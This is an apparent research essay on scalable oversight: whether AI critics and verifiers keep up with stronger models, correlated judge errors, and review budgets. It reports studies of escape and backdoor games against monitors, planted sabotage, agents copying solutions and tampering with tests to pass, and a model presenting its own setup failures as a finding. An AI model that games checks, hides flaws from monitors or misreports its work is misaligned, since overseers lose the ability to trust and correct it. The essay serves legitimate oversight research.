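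The game also needs problems with known answers, because the verifier learns from them. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues did not use known answers, which somewhat reduced accuracy. A developer could train a model on problems with known answers and hope that it also writes clearly on problems without them. Training solutions to be easy for a small verifier to check also made them easier for people to check. This is modest evidence that clear writing might carry over, though the verifier and the people were checking the same kind of problem.

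### Tasks that have no such form

Theorems can be written in a form that a machine can check, and so can programs whose purpose fits in a short specification. A machine can check only part of an experiment. It can confirm that the code ran and that the averages follow from the data, but a person has to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing.

The proof checker Lean can't yet check whether a research direction is good, because nobody knows how to write a formal statement that is true exactly when the direction is good. Suppose an AI recommends that a laboratory spend the next year on debate rather than on tools for inspecting a model's internal activity. Lean could check the theorems about debate that the AI cites, but not whether the arguments people care about are stable enough for those theorems to apply.

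Wentworth makes the same point using the example of choosing a refrigerator. If an AI system gave you a formal proof that one refrigerator was the best for you by your own long-term values, you couldn't tell whether the proof's definitions captured those values. A faster computer wouldn't help, because you would still lack the right statement to check.

Prover-verifier training is hard to use for judging research directions because the verifier needs many examples of good and bad directions, with labels that people trust. It may take years to find out whether a direction was good, and the laboratory usually learns only how the one it chose turned out.

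## Whether assisted raters keep pace as models grow stronger

AI models improve every few months, while the abilities of the people who check their work stay much the same. Optimists argue that AI critics can help because they improve too, since a developer can build the policy and the critic from the same model. On this view, a stronger model may be better at hiding flaws but should also be better at finding them, so if checking is easier than producing today, it should stay easier. Some results support this argument. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, larger models' critiques of their own summaries were helpful more often, and OpenAI's code reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs with little computing power.

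Building both from one model isn't enough, though. For raters with AI help to keep pace, four conditions have to hold:

1. Ability: the critic gets better at finding flaws at least as fast as the policy's flaws get harder to find.
2. Independence: the critic doesn't overlook the same flaws as the policy and the other checkers.
3. Budget: people have enough time to judge what the critics report.
4. Training pressure: the critic still finds flaws after the policy has trained against it.

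### Stronger models make less obvious mistakes

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models as both producers and checkers on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The models were then given samples of one another's solutions, without a reference answer, and labelled each one correct or incorrect.

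The checkers caught far fewer of the strong producers' mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every producer had got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't just due to strong models failing on harder problems. The researchers' case studies suggest it also arises because a weak model's wrong solution often contradicts itself, while a strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake.

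Suppose a weak producer is right 60% of the time and a strong one 80%. A checker accepts 95% of correct solutions from either, but rejects about 69% of the weak producer's wrong solutions and only about 17% of the strong one's. About 18% of the accepted solutions are then wrong in both cases, so someone who relies on them is hardly any safer with the strong producer, even though it makes half as many mistakes.

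In that comparison only the producer improved, whereas a developer would normally upgrade the checker too. Zhou and colleagues found that upgrading the checker helps only some of the time. Models that were better at solving problems were usually better at checking too, and on problems of medium difficulty the two abilities rose together almost linearly. On hard mathematics problems, though, checking accuracy levelled off at around 65%, where guessing gives 50%. When the solutions came from strong producers, GPT-4o was barely more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

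One cause may be that the checkers often worked out their own answer and compared it with the one they were checking. A model that checks this way has to solve the problem first, so checking can't be much easier for it than producing an answer. On hard problems its own answer is often wrong, and it then rejects correct work.

These models are now old, and their mistakes were unintentional, because nobody had trained a producer to get past a checker. The effect of stronger producers also appeared with reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, although the extra reasoning improved checking. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested planted flaws with much newer models. It found that people barely beat chance at telling flawed research from honest research, and that the best models found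 more of the flaws but still missed most.

### Who gains when both sides improve

A critic can be worse than the policy today and still be catching up. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how fast each side improves, using four games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to get past it:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
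- In Debate, two models argue opposite answers to a question, and the overseer judges which is right.
- In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a program so that it passes its ordinary tests but fails on an input of the opponent's choosing. The overseer inspects the program for hidden behaviour.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates the story and decides whether the escape succeeded.

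They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. An overseer with rating G beats an opponent with rating H with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each win half the time, and an overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time. Each model got separate ratings for the two roles in each game. The measure of its general ability was its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers.

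Engels and colleagues then fitted lines to show how many points in a game a model gains for each point of general ability. They expected a plateau at either end, where a model is too weak to play at all or already plays perfectly, as good players of noughts and crosses do. Between these plateaus, if both models gain 400 points of general ability, the overseer's lead changes by 400 × (m − k), where m is the slope of the overseer's line and k is the slope of the opponent's.

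The overseer's slope was steeper in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, which favors oversight. In Debate and Wargames, the opponents hardly improved at playing as their general capability grew. In Backdoor Code the opponent's slope was steeper, which can eventually erase any lead the overseer has. With hypothetical slopes of 0.5 for the overseer and 1 for the opponent, an overseer that starts 200 points ahead wins 76% of games at first, 50% after both models gain 400 general points, and 24% after both gain 800.

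In Backdoor Code, the game most like the problem of hidden flaws, stronger opponents did better only because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to escape the overseer than those from weaker ones. The backdoors were simple, and people would often have found them obvious, so it is hard to know whether the same would be true of subtler ones.

A critic built from the same model as the policy matches it in general ability. A developer might still prefer a weaker overseer, because a critic as capable as the policy might be untrustworthy for the same reasons as the policy. Engels and colleagues therefore also studied *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if three independent steps each have an 80% chance of success, the chance that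 all three succeed is about 51%.

They estimated the chance of success when the final model is 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge could win half of all debates by tossing a coin, so even the figure for Debate is poor. All four figures are rough because they depend on straight lines fitted to early models, and because the researchers prompted the opponents to deceive but didn't train them to. The slopes are probably more useful than the percentages, because a developer could measure them for a real method of oversight and see which side is improving faster.

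### Checkers with the same blind spots

A critic built from the same model as the policy matches it in ability but may miss the same things. A second critic helps only to the extent that it detects what the first one misses.

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw only 4% of the time. Now suppose neither ever notices a particular 15% of flaws, and their misses on the rest are independent. Each then misses about 6% of the rest, which keeps its overall rate at 20%. Adding the second checker now lowers the miss rate from 20% to only about 15.3%, and adding more checkers that miss the same 15% will never lower it below 15%.

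Current models do seem to share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If the errors of n forecasters have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their forecasts is worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1, while three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2.

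Larger panels have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models from seven families judge questions about everyday inference, and found that the panel was worth only about 2.2 independent votes. It did not do meaningfully better than its best single member. By the formula above, 2.2 votes from nine judges implies a correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than three independent votes.

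Using AI judges from different companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. It also cites earlier work in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable, which weakens the case for optimism. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same errors in two different kinds of AI judge, and switching to each vendor's more capable model didn't remove them. However, some of these errors may not be the models' fault, because when several judges disagreed with a human label, the study's data couldn't show whether the label was doubtful or the judges shared a blind spot.

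Models still differ enough to catch some of one another's mistakes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read a finished answer and measured how surprising it found the text. In one example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B assigns that year a low probability. The correct year is 1941. For an answer of T tokens, the measure is

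exp(−(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T),

where p₁ to p_T are the probabilities that the second model gives to the tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores about 1.2. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, it scores 10.

When a second model scored the first model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions for likely errors, a wrong answer scored higher than a right one 73% of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty ranked them correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The second model didn't have to be much stronger than the first, and a model of similar size from another family could work. The method had a smaller advantage on grade-school mathematics, and a stronger second model did help on open-ended trivia questions.

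A rater has good reason to look closer when two models disagree, but should trust their agreement less than the number of votes suggests. Gorbett and Jana's models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and nobody had trained them to write answers to which a second model would assign high probability.

A critic may also judge badly because it favours work like its own. Zhou and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which AI judges preferred their own outputs. This is a particular risk when the critic is built from the same model as the policy, because it is then in effect judging its own work.

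Recent models still make errors that such a critic could easily approve. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six of them on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error from Epoch's earlier tests. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of other models' output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A critic that also assumed the limit was high enough would find the experiment sensible and the result interesting.

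### More output, the same number of hours

Even if a critic finds every flaw, people still have to judge its reports and make decisions. If output grows eightfold, as it has for Anthropic's typical engineer, and review hours stay the same, code that once got an hour of review gets seven and a half minutes. To review it as carefully as before, people would need AI help that makes them eight times faster, and they would need to become faster still each time output grew.

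In the economic model of *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result falls much more slowly, because it depends on people's time and experience, and on how long they must wait to see the outcome. The model therefore predicts a widening gap between what AI systems can do and what people can afford to check. Catalini and colleagues think this explains why the first popular AI products were chatbots, image generators and tools for short pieces of code, whose output a person can judge in seconds.

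Companies may not wait for checking to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a piece of work earns a company $100 but has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that does $10,000 of damage, of which the company would pay only a tenth. A check that reliably finds the flaw costs $60. The company expects to make $80 without the check and about $40 with it, so it skips the check. Counting the damage to everyone else, the unchecked work loses $100 on average. Catalini and colleagues call this hidden cost a "Trojan Horse" externality and suggest liability rules that would make companies bear more of it.

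The supply of good raters could shrink too. People often become experts by doing routine work for years, and companies are automating much of that work. Meanwhile, experienced staff write down what they know for use as training data. If fewer people learn to judge difficult work, hiring more raters later will be hard, even for a company willing to pay.

The obvious way to save human time is to have AI models do the checking. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes this as already common, because human review hasn't kept pace with the amount of text models write. Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence when the models share blind spots. A developer who saves time this way therefore depends more on the checking models being independent.

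The conclusion that the gap must widen depends on human time continuing to limit checking, which is not true for some tasks. A computer can check the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, without anyone reading it line by line. People can also stop checking a task closely once a model is reliable at it. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and now partly automates that step. On the remaining tasks, the best models met about 65% of the requirements, and a person still had to find and fix the mistakes.

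Reliability on ordinary work is a poor reason to worry less about hidden flaws, though. A model that makes good charts 99 times out of 100 saves people a lot of time, but someone who has stopped looking closely will probably miss the flaw in the hundredth chart.

### How a policy adapts to its critic

All of this becomes harder when the critic's verdict is part of the policy's reward. Suppose that half of a policy's outputs are correct, 45% contain a flaw that the critic catches nine times in ten, and 5% contain a well-hidden flaw that it catches one time in ten. The critic passes every correct output. In a simplified version of training, the policy then produces each kind of output in proportion to how often that kind passed in the previous round:

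| | Correct outputs | Easily caught flaws | Well-hidden flaws | Share of flaws the critic catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 82% |
| After one round | 84.7% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 50% |
| After two rounds | 91.7% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 18% |

Training has removed the flaws that the critic catches, with no change to the critic and no attempt by the policy to deceive anyone. The outputs are much better overall, which is why developers train this way, but well-hidden flaws are more common than at the start, and the critic now helps little. Before training, the critic cut the share of flawed outputs from 50% to about 15%. After two rounds, it cuts that share from 8.3% to 6.9%. If the well-hidden flaws are also the dangerous ones, the policy has become more dangerous even though its average quality has risen.

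Real policies can also learn new behaviour that makes flaws harder to find. For example, Wen and colleagues' model wrote tangled programs after training on two simple tests. So a measurement of a critic's performance before training can be badly out of date by the end.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team behind the Qwen models, argues that for coding agents, checking is becoming harder than producing. Agents can now easily write elaborate programs that look like solutions. It is harder to decide whether a program does what the user wanted, because users rarely state everything they want and often notice a missing requirement only when a program gets it wrong. Any automatic check therefore only approximates the user's intent, and the longer a policy trains against that check, the less reliably a passing result shows that the program does what the user wanted.

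The Qwen team wants a check to be practical to use throughout training, to reflect what the user really wants, and to resist exploitation by a policy. It argues that most existing checks have only two of these qualities. Software tests and AI judges are both practical to use throughout training. Tests are fairly hard to fool but cover little of what a user wants. AI judges cover more, but a stronger policy can exploit them. Human experts are good at recognizing what a user wants and are hard to fool, but they can't review enough outputs.

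Producing a plausible program has become easy, while establishing that it is right is hard. The claim that checking has become harder than producing compares these two tasks. Producing a correct program may still be harder than checking one. But a weak check rewards the policy for producing plausible programs, so the claim fairly describes what can happen in training.

The team trained agents to fix real software problems and used tests to decide whether each attempt succeeded. It had removed later changes from each project's history, since these could reveal the solution, and had cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. In about 4% of attempts, the agent still found an existing solution to copy, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall. When the agent tampered with the tests, only 47% of attempts passed. Training would therefore tend to encourage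 the copying that the team hadn't managed to block.

### Retraining the critic

Developers can respond by improving the critic, and *The Verification Horizon* also provides good evidence that this works. The team added an AI judge that screened out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and a monitor that checked how the agent reached its solution as well as whether the solution passed. On three benchmarks of software problems, the rate at which agents passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the rate at which they passed honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both are shares of all the tasks, the overall pass rate fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who watched only that rate would have thought the new checks had made things worse, even though the agents had become much better at the work.

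The Qwen team concludes that no fixed check can last and that developers must keep rebuilding checks as policies improve. Optimists can accept this because they already envision a critic that trains alongside the policy. In the debate experiment by Kenton and colleagues, training the critic this way stopped its accuracy from collapsing.

Whether the critic keeps up in the long run depends mainly on how quickly developers discover the flaws it misses. Suppose each round of training produces ten new kinds of flaw that get past the critic. After each round, the developer discovers some share of all the kinds still getting past and retrains the critic to catch them. If the developer discovers half of them each time, the number still getting past settles at about ten. If the developer discovers only a tenth, the number climbs towards 90, even though the critic is still retrained after every round.

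The flaws the critic misses have to be found through problems with known answers, failures in use, people who read a few outputs very closely, or a different critic that the developer keeps out of training. The Qwen team had an easier case, because an agent that looks up a published solution leaves a record of the commands it ran. Once someone thought of looking for this, finding more examples took little effort. A research argument with a subtle error leaves no such record, and if nobody recognises the error, retraining teaches the critic to approve it.

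A policy can't adapt to a critic that is kept out of its training. If this critic finds many flaws that the training critic missed, the training critic needs work. If it finds few, the policy may be good, or the two critics may share a blind spot. The developer also has to avoid using the held-out critic too often. If the policy fails this final check and the developer keeps adjusting the training until it passes, the developer has begun to select policies for passing that check too.
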